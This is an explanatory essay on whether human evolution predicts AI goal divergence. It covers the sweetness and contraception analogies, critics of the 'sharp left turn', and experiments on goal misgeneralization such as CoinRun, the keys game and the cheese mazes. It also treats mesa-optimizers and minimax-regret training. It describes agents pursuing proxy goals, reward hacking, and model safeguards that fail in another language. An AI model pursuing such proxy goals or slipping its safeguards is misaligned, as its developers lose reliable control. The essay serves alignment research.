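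Another sceptical argument is that a model's aims seem merely borrowed from the people who shaped its training, much as a trackpad has the function of moving a cursor only because people designed it to. Teleosemantics aims to explain how anything comes to be about anything, so it has to rely on selection that doesn't already involve somebody's intentions. Machine training involves the intentions of developers and of the people who rate answers. Training therefore cannot explain where content originally came from, but a trained system may still have desires, since people bred sheepdogs on purpose and the dogs still seem to want to herd.

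Some philosophers deny that history matters at all. Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical copy of himself that comes into existence by chance. On teleosemantic theories, Swampman has no beliefs or desires, although Davidson's friends could not tell the two apart. Similarly, if a computer fault produced the same weights as a trained model's, the new model would behave the same way but, on these theories, would have no desires.

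Many people find this absurd. Millikan and Neander reply that their theories describe what content really is, and that first impressions are a poor guide. People in 1700 might have mistaken a liquid that looked like water for water, because they didn't know water's chemical composition. But even if Millikan and Neander are right, the accidental model would be exactly as helpful or as dangerous as the trained one. A real model's training history is still useful evidence about what it will do, because developers know much more about how they trained it than about what its weights mean.

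## Human taste for sweetness, and what evolution says about AI training

People have long disagreed about how much an AI system's history reveals about its later behavior, and the debate usually starts from human evolution. Our ancestors evolved a liking for sweet food when sweet food was rich in energy, and people now satisfy that liking with drinks that contain almost no energy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its web supplement that AI systems will diverge from their training in a similar way.

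### What the tongue detects

Two proteins, T1R2 and T1R3, form the sweet receptor on the surface of some taste cells. When sugars such as glucose and sucrose bind to it, the cell sends a signal towards the brain. The receptor responds to a molecule's shape, which is only loosely connected with how much energy it provides. Starch contains about as much energy per gram as sugar but has little taste, and fat contains more than twice as much but isn't sweet. Sucralose, which chemists make by adding chlorine to sucrose, is about 600 times as sweet as sugar, but the body gets almost no energy from it.

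Sweetness was a good guide to food for our ancestors, because the sweet things in the wild were mostly ripe fruit and honey. The Hadza, who live partly by foraging in northern Tanzania, get about 15% of their calories from honey and rate it as their favourite food. Living foragers are an imperfect guide to our ancestors, but ancestral diets probably contained little that was sweet without providing energy. Newborn babies prefer sweet liquids. Cats, whose ancestors ate almost nothing but meat, have a broken copy of the gene for T1R2, part of the sweet taste receptor, and take no interest in sugar.

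At least one plant seems to have evolved a way to trigger the sweet receptor without relying on sugar, long before chemists found one. The fruit of *Pentadiplandra brazzeana*, a West African shrub, contains a protein hundreds of times sweeter than sugar. Making this protein presumably takes much less energy than filling the fruit with sugar. Animals eat the fruit and spread the seeds. Gorillas carry mutations in T1R3 that may stop them from tasting the protein, and biologists have suggested that selection favoured gorillas that did not waste time on the fruit.

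For people, the more serious problem is too much real sugar. Britain rationed sugar until September 1953, and consumption nearly doubled when rationing ended. A 2024 study in *Science* compared people born shortly before and after that date. Those who had been in the womb and early childhood during rationing had about a 35% lower risk of type 2 diabetes and a 20% lower risk of high blood pressure decades later. The ration was close to what health authorities now recommend, so the harm came from the quantity. Sweetness still indicates energy in a cake, but most people eating it no longer benefit from extra energy.

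### When sweetness brings no energy

In a trial published in 2025 by researchers at the University of Southern California, 75 young adults drank water, a sugar drink and an equally sweet sucralose drink on separate days. They were hungrier after sucralose than after sugar, and had more blood flow in the hypothalamus, a part of the brain that helps regulate appetite. Sucralose also raised this blood flow compared with water, but participants reported no difference in hunger between the two. Sucralose therefore failed to reduce hunger the way sugar does, but didn't increase it compared with water.

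This doesn't necessarily lead people to eat more in the long run. In the European SWEET trial, also published in 2025, 341 overweight adults spent two months losing weight and then ten months on a healthy diet. One group replaced sugary products with versions containing sweeteners, while the other avoided sweeteners. After a year, the first group had kept off 1.6 kilograms more on average.

People's liking for sweetness seems stable. In the Sweet Tooth Trial, 180 adults in the Netherlands spent six months on diets with few, some or many sweet foods. None of the diets changed how much they liked sweet tastes.

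Experiments on mice reveal a second mechanism. Researchers at Columbia University gave mice a choice between sugar water and artificially sweetened water. The mice drank both at first, but within two days they drank almost only the sugar water. Mice that could not taste sweetness learned the same preference, because cells in the gut detect glucose, but not the sweetener, and signal to the brain through the vagus nerve.

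People can also reason about food. Many choose a diet drink because they know it contains no energy. They seek the sweet taste while avoiding the energy it normally signals, although that energy is presumably why natural selection preserved the liking for sweetness. Whether the drink gives them what they wanted depends on what the desire for sweetness is about, and theories of content differ on that.

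### Contraception and the wish for children

Contraception lets people have sex without having children, much as sucralose lets them taste sweetness without getting energy. The United Nations estimates that women now have about 2.25 children on average worldwide, compared with about five in the 1960s. The average is below 2.1, the level at which a population with low mortality replaces itself, in more than half of all countries, and it was 0.75 in South Korea in 2024.

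Modern contraception cannot explain the whole decline, because much of it happened earlier. Women in the United States had about seven children on average in 1800 and fewer than four in 1900, sixty years before the pill. French couples began having smaller families in the eighteenth century, mainly through withdrawal and abstinence. Some foraging peoples have practised infanticide when they could not carry or feed another child. People have long weighed children against other things they want, and contraception made it much easier to act on what they decide.

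Counting births also exaggerates how far people have departed from the past. The human population grew very slowly for most of its history, so women who reached adulthood must have had, on average, only slightly more than two children who also reached adulthood. Roughly half of all children died young, so this took four or more births. If about 95% now survive, the worldwide average of 2.25 births per woman produces about 2.1 adults. That is close to the long-run level, although South Korea's average is far below it. The striking change is that people could now raise many more children than their ancestors could, but most don't try to.

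Birth rates reflect everything that affects the decision to have children, so low rates don't show that the drive for children has disappeared. Someone who wants three children may have only one because of rent. In a 2025 survey of about 14,000 people in 14 countries, the UN Population Fund found that 39% thought money had limited or would limit the size of their family.

In *A lot of people want kids*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that wanting children is different from wanting to spread one's genes. They point out that sperm banks pay their donors, whereas men who wanted above all to spread their genes would pay the sperm banks. They also imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with other machinery, preventing every illness without changing the person's character. They expect that most parents would eventually be delighted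 for their children to have it.

Soares asks in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* whether you would agree to be killed and replaced by something that used your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible.

Hardly anyone would, and both thought experiments are convincing evidence that people rarely value their genes for their own sake. But the parents in the first one still want children and want them to be healthy. The example shows both a drive that no longer spreads DNA and a concern for children that survives an extraordinary change in technology.

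### From human drives to trained ones

The argument from evolution to AI has four steps:

1. Natural selection keeps whichever useful mechanism is easiest to stumble upon. A taste for sugar needed only a receptor and a link to an existing reward system, while a preference for nutrition would have needed concepts that our ancestors' brains lacked.
2. The easiest mechanism responds to a proxy for the benefit, such as sweetness.
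3. Intelligence and technology create new options, and the options that best satisfy the proxy no longer bring the benefit.
4. Gradient descent also keeps whatever most easily improves performance. A trained AI will therefore acquire proxies too, and they will separate from the intended goal once the AI has new options.

*Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says the book uses ice cream as its example. Humans evolved a taste for sugar in an environment without ice cream, and now they like ice cream. From such cases, the book concludes that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained" (quoted in Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*). The reviewer calls this central claim barely justified.

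The biology supports the first two steps reasonably well. Besides sweetness, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mentions studies in which beavers plugged holes in response to the sound of running water but ignored visible leaks that researchers had made silent. A beaver that wanted to keep its pond full would have plugged those leaks too.

But selection doesn't always stop at the easiest mechanism. Mice have a glucose sensor in the gut as well as a sweet receptor on the tongue. Animals have presumably often swallowed things that were less nutritious than they tasted, so better discrimination was worth the extra biological machinery. Gulls had never encountered giant green eggs, so they were under no similar pressure to tell them from real ones.

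If AI developers suspect that a model will pursue a proxy in some situation, they can create that situation thousands of times during training and penalise the model when it does. This is an advantage over natural selection, but it only covers situations that the developers think of and can recreate convincingly, and a capable AI may find options that did not occur to them.

### Was fitness ever the target?

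Some critics deny that evolution optimised humans for genetic fitness. Suppose a breeder lets only her yellowest canaries mate. Genes for yellow feathers then have the highest fitness, but she was selecting for yellowness, and fitness only measures how strongly. In the same way, natural selection favoured particular traits, and these changed with the environment, as when thick fur spreads in a cold climate and disappears in a warm one.

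On this view, selection favoured people who wanted sex, wanted children and cared for the children they had, and people still do all three. Training an AI to care about people would be like selecting humans to care about their offspring, which seems to have worked. It might work more reliably with AI, since developers can keep rewarding the same thing for as long as they like.

Natural selection has no target, as critics say, but the argument depends only on the claim that a taste for sweetness spread because of its effects and no longer reliably has them. Selection also doesn't favour traits arbitrarily. Fur spreads in the cold because it helps animals survive and reproduce there, which is why biologists can use a single measure, fitness, to describe changes in traits as different as fur and taste.

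The objection does show that the size of the divergence depends on where we measure it. A taste for sweetness still reliably leads people to sugar. It leads them to useful energy less reliably, and its connection with how many grandchildren they have is now weak or even negative. Similarly, AI training may succeed completely in producing answers that people approve of, less well in producing correct answers, and worse still in leaving people better off. If the developer's goal is to leave people better off, producing answers they approve of is not enough.

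### Eight billion humans

Jacob Cannell accepts the comparison with evolution but argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that it is an example of successful alignment. By his measure, the number of copies of a species' genes, humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape species. This is plausible, since there are about eight billion people and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. Boudry and Friederich add in *The Selfish Machine* that humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the mass of mammals.

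Cannell also argues that if intelligence usually broke the link between drives and reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of intelligent species that stopped reproducing, but nobody has found any. This is weak evidence because human-level intelligence seems to have evolved only once on Earth and because, as Cannell acknowledges, we could not be here to discuss it if our own ancestors had stopped reproducing.

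A commenter under the essay objected that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not large populations. A gene whose carriers have slightly more offspring than other members of the species will spread through the whole species, even if each additional copy lowers everybody's reproduction a little and the species eventually dies out. By this relative measure, people who choose to have one child when they could raise six are doing badly. Cannell replied that such details don't matter, because humans are not a failure on any reasonable measure.

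The commenter has the better account of natural selection, but Cannell's comparison still matters for AI. People wanted food, safety and living children, and pursuing those things with better technology produced eight billion people, even though people have never aimed to maximize the number of human genes. Proxies can therefore serve the original benefit extremely well for a long time, even in very capable beings. Concluding that an AI's proxies will lead to a terrible outcome requires a further argument about how far they diverge from that benefit and what happens when they do.

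We also don't yet know how the human case will turn out. The UN expects the world's population to peak in the 2080s and then decline. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that our drives will move further from genetic fitness as technology improves. Other commenters under Cannell's essay expect selection to correct this, because people who want large families will leave more descendants. Both may be right, but selection takes many more generations than technological change does.

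### Genomes and weights

Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, gives a mathematical reason to compare selection with training. Under some assumptions, the expected change in a trait follows the gradient of fitness, meaning the direction in which fitness rises fastest. A standard equation in genetics expresses a similar result:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = G\,\nabla \ln \bar{W}$$

Here $\bar{z}$ is a list of the population's average traits, $\bar{W}$ is its average fitness, and $G$ describes how much inherited variation the traits have and how they vary together. Gradient descent changes a network's weights $\theta$ by

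$$\Delta\theta = -\alpha\,\nabla L$$

where $L$ is the training penalty and $\alpha$ the step size. Both processes take small steps in a direction that helps immediately, without foresight.

However, $\bar{z}$ changes only through genes, while $\theta$ includes every weight in the network. The AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, considers this difference decisive. (The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new areas and the methods for controlling it fail.) Natural selection adjusts the genes that build a brain, the brain then learns for a lifetime, and death erases most of what it learned. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in twenty years, while selection takes one step. Gradient descent instead directly adjusts the weights that produce a language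 model's behaviour.

Pope concludes that ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs. An AI that behaves badly after release has the same weights it had at the end of training, but a child born today has a new brain that learns in modern surroundings. People crave ice cream only after they have eaten it, or something like it, and their brains have rewarded them for it. The equivalent in AI would be a developer rewarding a model for behaviour the developer wanted to avoid.

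This is the best criticism of the ice cream example. The learning worked as usual, and the problem was what the brain rewarded. But that reward system is inherited, and it still treats sweetness as good where sugar is cheap. Newborns' liking for sweet liquids and the unchanged preferences in the Sweet Tooth Trial suggest that experience doesn't easily change it. Human evolution is therefore a better warning about rewards that stand in for something else than about trained systems in new situations. Developers also write imperfect rewards, but they can inspect and replace them much faster than selection can alter a taste receptor.

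Pope goes further and argues that if we understand the mechanism that made humans diverge from genetic fitness, and AI training lacks that mechanism, then we can learn nothing about AI from evolution. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution provides no evidence* that this standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. Mowshowitz is right that a partial resemblance can provide some evidence, but it provides less the more completely the differences explain the result.

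Barnett and colleagues, writing on the blog of the AI company Mechanize, agree with Pope that human learning is a closer parallel to gradient descent than evolution is. They argue that a person raised where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will predictably come to think so too, so "you do get what you train for". The argument works well for opinions but less well for conduct. Medieval merchants grew up in such a culture, and some devised contracts to disguise the interest they charged.

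Yudkowsky and Soares accept that evolution and AI training differ but don't find the difference reassuring. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that the human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases, or 750 megabytes. The 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 language model, take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, over a thousand times as much. Selection had to build a whole brain from a small genome, so it favoured simple solutions. The simplest way to make a creature that looked like a good friend was often to make one that was a good friend. Gradient descent has room for vast numbers of separate conversational patterns, so it can make a model act friendly without making it a good friend.

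This is possible, but the extra room could equally hold a complicated intended goal that would never fit in a genome. The reply also changes the argument. Sweetness was supposed to be informative because gradient descent resembles natural selection. If the claim is now that gradient descent is more dangerous because it differs from natural selection, the evidence has to come from trained networks rather than from sweetness.

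### Wolves into dogs

Several critics prefer to compare AI training with animal breeding, because developers choose what to reward. Boudry and Friederich develop this comparison in reply to the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued that competition between AI systems will favour selfish ones. They argue that a process can be more or less Darwinian. In typical natural selection, variation is undirected, changes are small, offspring inherit from one or two parents, and nobody plans the outcome. AI developers, by contrast, redesign whole systems, borrow ideas from their rivals and decide which models to release.

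AI systems are domesticated in the sense that people control their reproduction. Boudry and Friederich warn that this doesn't make them safe, since people also breed dogs to attack. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves and competed without human supervision could become very dangerous.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument concerns proxies and does not depend on competition between AI systems, so the comparison with breeding answers only part of it. Boudry and Friederich quote a remark by Darwin that helps Yudkowsky and Soares's side: "Man can act only on external and visible characters". A breeder can select dogs for gentle behavior but cannot directly select the reason for it, and developers who score a model's answers have the same difficulty. Breeding also has unintended effects, such as the breathing problems of bulldogs bred for flat faces.

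*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* makes the most hopeful case. Dogs have smaller adrenal glands than wolves and respond to human faces with oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, and many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. Gradient descent should do better than breeders, because it adjusts each weight instead of waiting for a useful mutation. The essay's caveat is that good dogs might not make good rulers, since superintelligent dogs might replace humanity with owners who played with them more.

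The essay's most important point is that a language model learns ideas from text, including the idea of what its developers want. It can explain that idea, and later training can connect it to the model's behaviour. By contrast, a dog's genome contains no idea of what people want from a dog, just as our ancestors' genomes contained no idea of nutrition.

This weakens the argument's first step. A taste for sugar was easier to evolve than a preference for nutrition because there was no existing concept of nutrition for selection to use. Pretraining gives a language model a concept of helping people before anyone rewards it for being helpful, so acting on that concept may be one of the easiest ways to earn reward. But pretraining also gives it concepts of flattery, tests and graders, so the availability of the intended goal doesn't tell us which concept training will connect to the model's behaviour.

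### How much one case can show

The philosopher William MacAskill argued that developers have tools evolution lacked, such as testing a model in many environments and examining its internal workings. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, agrees that developers have many such tools but doubts that these will be enough for superintelligence. He says evolution was only ever one way to see that the link between training and a mind's final goals is complicated.

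Bensinger then restates the argument without evolution. Training for success tends to produce minds with many internal forces that happen to balance at success. Current AI systems show signs of such forces. Companies' attempts to fix the resulting problems seem to hide them without removing the causes, so a model's safeguards may fail when the user switches to Portuguese. This version is easier to test because its second and third claims concern systems researchers can examine.

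A simple calculation shows how much the human case could add. Suppose we are equally unsure whether harmful divergence from the intended goal is common in AI training, occurring in 90% of cases, or rare, occurring in 10%. Let $r$ be the probability that human evolution resembles AI training closely enough for the same rate to apply to it. If it doesn't, let the human result be equally likely, at 50%, whichever is true of AI. After seeing that humans diverged, the probability that divergence is common in AI training is

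$$P(\text{common} \mid \text{humans diverged}) = 0.9\,r + 0.5\,(1 - r)$$

| Probability that the resemblance is close enough | Probability that divergence is common in AI training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.90 |

Pope's position corresponds to the top row, and evolution alone justifies much confidence only near the bottom row. The differences between genomes and weights make a low value of $r$ more reasonable than a high one.

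Even these figures are generous, because they treat humans as a single case that somebody picked without knowing the result. Yudkowsky and Soares chose sweetness and sex because those drives diverged from what evolution selected them for, much as C. S. Lewis chose hunger because it has an object. Thirst still leads people to water, and pain makes them pull their hands away from a hot stove. There is no agreed list of human drives, so nobody can calculate what proportion have gone wrong.

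The human cases show that a process which keeps whatever works can produce highly capable beings whose drives no longer bring the original benefit. Good results during training therefore do not guarantee that a system has the intended goal. To find out how often training produces a different goal, researchers have to study trained systems. They cannot rerun human evolution with a different taste receptor, but they can train the same network many times, change one feature of its surroundings and count how often it learns the wrong goal.

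## The game agent that ignored the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level, dodges monsters and other obstacles, and tries to reach a coin at the right end. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test whether agents, which are networks trained to choose the character's moves, can handle levels they have never seen. A program generates a practically unlimited supply of levels. The agent earns reward only by touching the coin.

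Langosco, Koch and colleagues used this game in the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). They trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin in its usual place, then tested it on levels with the coin somewhere else. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

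### How often the agent missed the coin

An agent that always heads right will touch many coins by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude program that moved and jumped to the right without looking at the screen got it in 55.50%. The researchers think the trained agent did slightly better only because it had learned to survive. In one level, the trained agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin in plain view behind the agent.

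Langosco and colleagues instead estimated how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see. Their trained agent missed the coin less often, so it may have been weakly attracted to coins, but its tendency to run right was clearly stronger.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often, and placing it at random in more levels reduced the misses further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a later DeepMind paper, replicated the original failure. It also found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level learned to collect them anywhere in the level.

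The coin agent had kept its skills, since an agent that had lost them would have died or got stuck. It also wasn't reward hacking, which would have earned a high score, because it scored badly on a reward function that correctly expressed what the designers wanted.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to measure whether an agent has lost a skill or misdirected it. They compare how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if it were following fixed reactions to its immediate surroundings. They tested this on grid paths they had generated themselves. The method assigned a 0.9999 probability of goal pursuit both to paths that reached the goal and to paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position. It assigned 0.07 to paths in which the agent wandered until it hit a memorised route. This shows that the definition works in a simple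 case, but the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger ones.

### Two goals that earn the same reward

If the coin is always at the right-hand end, seeking coins and running right earn the same reward in every level. Training strengthens whichever tendency led to the reward, and this could be either one, so training on more levels of the same kind cannot distinguish between them.

Suppose instead that a fraction $p$ of the training levels have the coin elsewhere, and that each coin is worth 1 point. A perfect coin-seeker averages 1. Let a right-runner get every coin at the end of a level and, as a rough figure from Armstrong and colleagues' crude program, 55.5% of the others by accident. Its average is

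$$(1-p) + 0.555\,p = 1 - 0.445\,p$$

| Share of levels with the coin elsewhere | Right-runner's average | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.9996 | 0.0004 |
| 2% | 0.9911 | 0.0089 |
| 10% | 0.9555 | 0.0445 |
| 100% | 0.555 | 0.445 |

At 2%, the right-runner could make up its shortfall by surviving about one more level in a hundred. Even this small difference changed the agent's behaviour. Out of 100,000 levels, 2,000 favour going to the coin and none favours running past it. The updates from those 2,000 levels are rare but not weak, so the small advantage accumulates over a long training run.

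If the coin is at the end of every training level, training can't favor an agent that seeks the coin over one that just runs to the end. Similarly, selection can't act on gulls' preference for giant green eggs if their colony has no such eggs.

### What the training method favours

When two goals earn the same reward in training, what the agent learns depends on which goal is easier to learn with its network and training method. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy when it is simpler than the intended goal or provides more frequent feedback. Running right is very simple because the direction is the same in every level.

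The paper's game of keys and chests illustrates frequent feedback. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy, and the agent learned to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

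It is hard to predict which features a network will favour. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When later offered a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. By contrast, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find objects such as red crosses and blue rings, and found that shape usually influenced the agents' later choices more than colour did. Both groups used image-processing networks and the same training algorithm, so the preference must depend on finer details, such as the objects themselves.

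Brown and Young trained 108 agents on either one goal or two goals in succession, then gave each agent 276 pairs of objects to choose between. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although nothing in the training required this. For each agent, the researchers scored every object based on some of the agent's choices. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

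Goals from the first stage of training also persisted through the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises the goal's value until it reaches a fixed level. Suppose this level is 10 and the agent learns all features equally fast:

| Training so far | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 5 | 5 | 0 |
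| Red cross, then red ring | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

In the second stage, red already contributes 5, so only 5 points remain to share between red and ring. The agent ends up valuing crosses more than rings, although its latest goal was a ring. The trained agents showed the same pattern: an established feature held back the learning of a new one. But a version of the model that ignored training order predicted their choices almost as well, so order probably explains only a small part of the differences between agents. Each agent was trained only once, and all of them worked in mazes.

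### Learned optimizers

The coin agent may have learned little more than a habit of pressing right and jumping over obstacles. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) were concerned about more powerful systems. They define an *optimizer* as a system that searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

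Gradient descent is an optimizer, and the network it trains could be one too. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimizer*, or learned optimizer. Its objective is whatever led to good results in training, which may be a proxy for the objective the programmers wrote into the reward function.

They use a simple model to explain why training might produce internal search. Suppose an agent faces $N$ situations that each need a different strategy. Training can apply a total effort $P$, measured by how far it narrows down the possible strategies. It can spend part of this effort, $f(x)$, on building a network that does an amount $x$ of searching for itself. The rest goes on tuning the network separately for each situation. The total help available in one situation is

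$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

This is greatest when $f'(x) = N$, if $P$ is large enough. An ability to search helps in all $N$ situations, while separate tuning helps in only one, so search is worth up to $N$ times as much effort. In this model, the case for a learned optimizer grows stronger as the situations become more varied. The model ignores many practical difficulties, such as whether gradient descent can build a search procedure in small steps that each improve performance.

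A training environment can contain enough information to identify the right goal without that information affecting which goal training selects. In one of their examples, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay makes it possible to tell that the reward comes from the lamp and not the button. But an optimizer whose goal is to press the button and one whose goal is to light the lamp both press the button as often as they can, so they earn the same reward.

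A learned optimizer with a proxy objective could also be more inventive than an agent that has only learned a bad habit. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose objective is to fill its vacuum cleaner with dust. It cleans the floor well in training, then finds a potted plant and vacuums up the soil. It didn't need to be rewarded for this first, because it can work out new ways to achieve its objective.

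The coin agent provides no evidence of this kind of search, as Langosco and colleagues acknowledge. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports good evidence of it in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place. The agent had no built-in planner, but the researchers found plans in its network's internal activity, and altering those plans changed the agent's moves. The agent also benefited from extra time to compute. Networks can therefore learn to plan, but the study did not examine an agent with the wrong goal.

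### Training on the worst case

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, suggest changing the training objective. Developers usually train an agent to earn the highest average reward over many levels, but in practice training stops at an agent that is only close to the best. If "close" means within 0.01 points of the best average, the right-runner in the earlier example is good enough even when 2% of the levels have the coin elsewhere. They prove more generally that an agent that pursues the proxy in every level can count as nearly optimal if the levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal are rare enough.

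The alternative uses *regret*, the difference between the best possible result in a level and the agent's own result. For an agent $\pi$ in a level $\theta$, with $V$ as the expected reward, this is

$$G(\pi,\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi',\theta) - V(\pi,\theta)$$

*Minimax regret* means choosing the agent whose largest regret in any level is as small as possible. The right-runner's average regret is only $0.445\,p$, but its regret is 1 in any level where it runs past the coin, however rare those levels are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent close to the minimax optimum also does nearly as well as possible on the intended goal, whatever mixture of the available levels it later meets.

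Maximising the worst-case reward instead would not be enough. If one level is impossible, every agent scores zero there, so good and bad agents have the same worst-case reward. Every agent also has zero regret in that level, so a comparison based on regret depends on the levels where agents could have done better.

In practice, an adversary, a second program, searches for levels where the agent has high regret and trains the agent on them. This is like bringing giant green eggs to a gull colony every season until selection removes the birds' preference for them. The adversary's search doesn't require identifying the proxy in advance.

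Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three mazes, varying the share of levels that separated the intended goal from a proxy. Ordinary training on average reward needed quite a large share:

| Usual training levels | Rare levels that separate the goals | Share needed by ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
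| Few keys and many chests | Many keys and few chests | About 10% |

In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels was enough for the agent to learn to pursue it. This may be because an agent that runs right often touches coins by accident and is rewarded for it, while a mouse that goes straight to the corner of a maze rarely finds cheese anywhere else.

The regret methods did better in most cases. With cheese in the corner, all of them led the agent to the cheese when only 1% of levels separated the goals, and some needed even fewer. The most successful adversary created new levels by editing existing ones and used the best possible score in each. It worked in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. But those scores were available only because the researchers had written a program to solve the mazes, which is rarely possible in realistic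 tasks.

A more practical adversary estimates the best possible score in each level from the highest score the agent has achieved there. In the keys-and-chests game, the level-editing adversary did worse than ordinary training when it used this estimate. The agent rarely got a high score by chance in levels with few chests, so the adversary underestimated the agent's regret there and neglected the levels that mattered most. The methods also need levels that separate the goals, so when the training levels included none, the adversary succeeded only if its edits could create some.

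The proof also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels. If a grader makes mistakes in unusual cases, an adversary that selects such cases may train the agent on those mistakes.

Armstrong and colleagues, two of whom work at the company Aligned AI, tried supplying the missing information in a different way. Their program used levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward there, to produce two guesses about the goal. A person then chose the right guess from pictures representing each one. After further training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The method needed only one answer from a person, but it is proprietary and the researchers tested it on only one game.

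### Whether the agent wanted the wall

In training, the coin lay beside a wall at the end of the level, so an agent whose goal was to reach the wall would have behaved much like one whose goal was to go right. To tell these goals apart, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through it every time.

However, the agent also had a *critic*, a component that estimates future reward and helps train the part that chooses the moves. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and they were not discernibly different when a coin was visible. "It wanted the wall" therefore reasonably describes what the critic had learned to value, though it is false of the part that moved the character.

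A third answer comes from the agent's training history, in which running right was useful because it led to the coin. On David Papineau's account of desire, the agent's drive might therefore be for coins, and running past one would be an error, much like a frog snapping at a pellet. This may be correct about what the drive is for, but it would have been a poor way to predict where the agent would go.

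In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. If a mouse runs to some cheese, its goal might be that piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. We can always add conditions to the goal, such as eating the cheese now and not later. They conclude that a measurement shows how well an observer's model fits the system, not a goal the system has independently of that model.

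They are right that observers choose which goals to test and that nobody can test them all, but some descriptions are still better than others. The experiment with the permeable wall clearly answered a well-defined question, and anyone who repeated it should get the same answer. If two descriptions predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, the choice between them may be a matter of convenience, but it doesn't affect what the agent will do.

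In practice, observers see an agent in only some situations. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive mathematical limits on how well past behaviour can predict what an agent will do in a new environment, even assuming that a model of the world guides the agent. These limits are a good reason to look inside the network as well.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this will help, because different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against looking for goals inside a particular network, since researchers can also study its activity while it works and change it to see what happens.

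Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. In training, the cheese had always been near the top-right corner. When it was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers examined about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the two. Using three measures of distance, they could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The agent was more likely to reach cheese that was closer in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for the length of the path.

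The researchers found eleven channels, or grids of numbers, inside the network that track the cheese's position. Changing one number in one of these channels, out of 32,768 at that stage of the network, often sent the agent to a different part of the maze. This gave only partial control, and moving the actual cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. Still, the experiment shows that the agent's attraction to cheese has an identifiable physical basis. The agent had a tendency towards both the cheese and the corner, and the layout of the maze influenced which one prevailed, so it would be wrong to say simply that it wanted one or the other.

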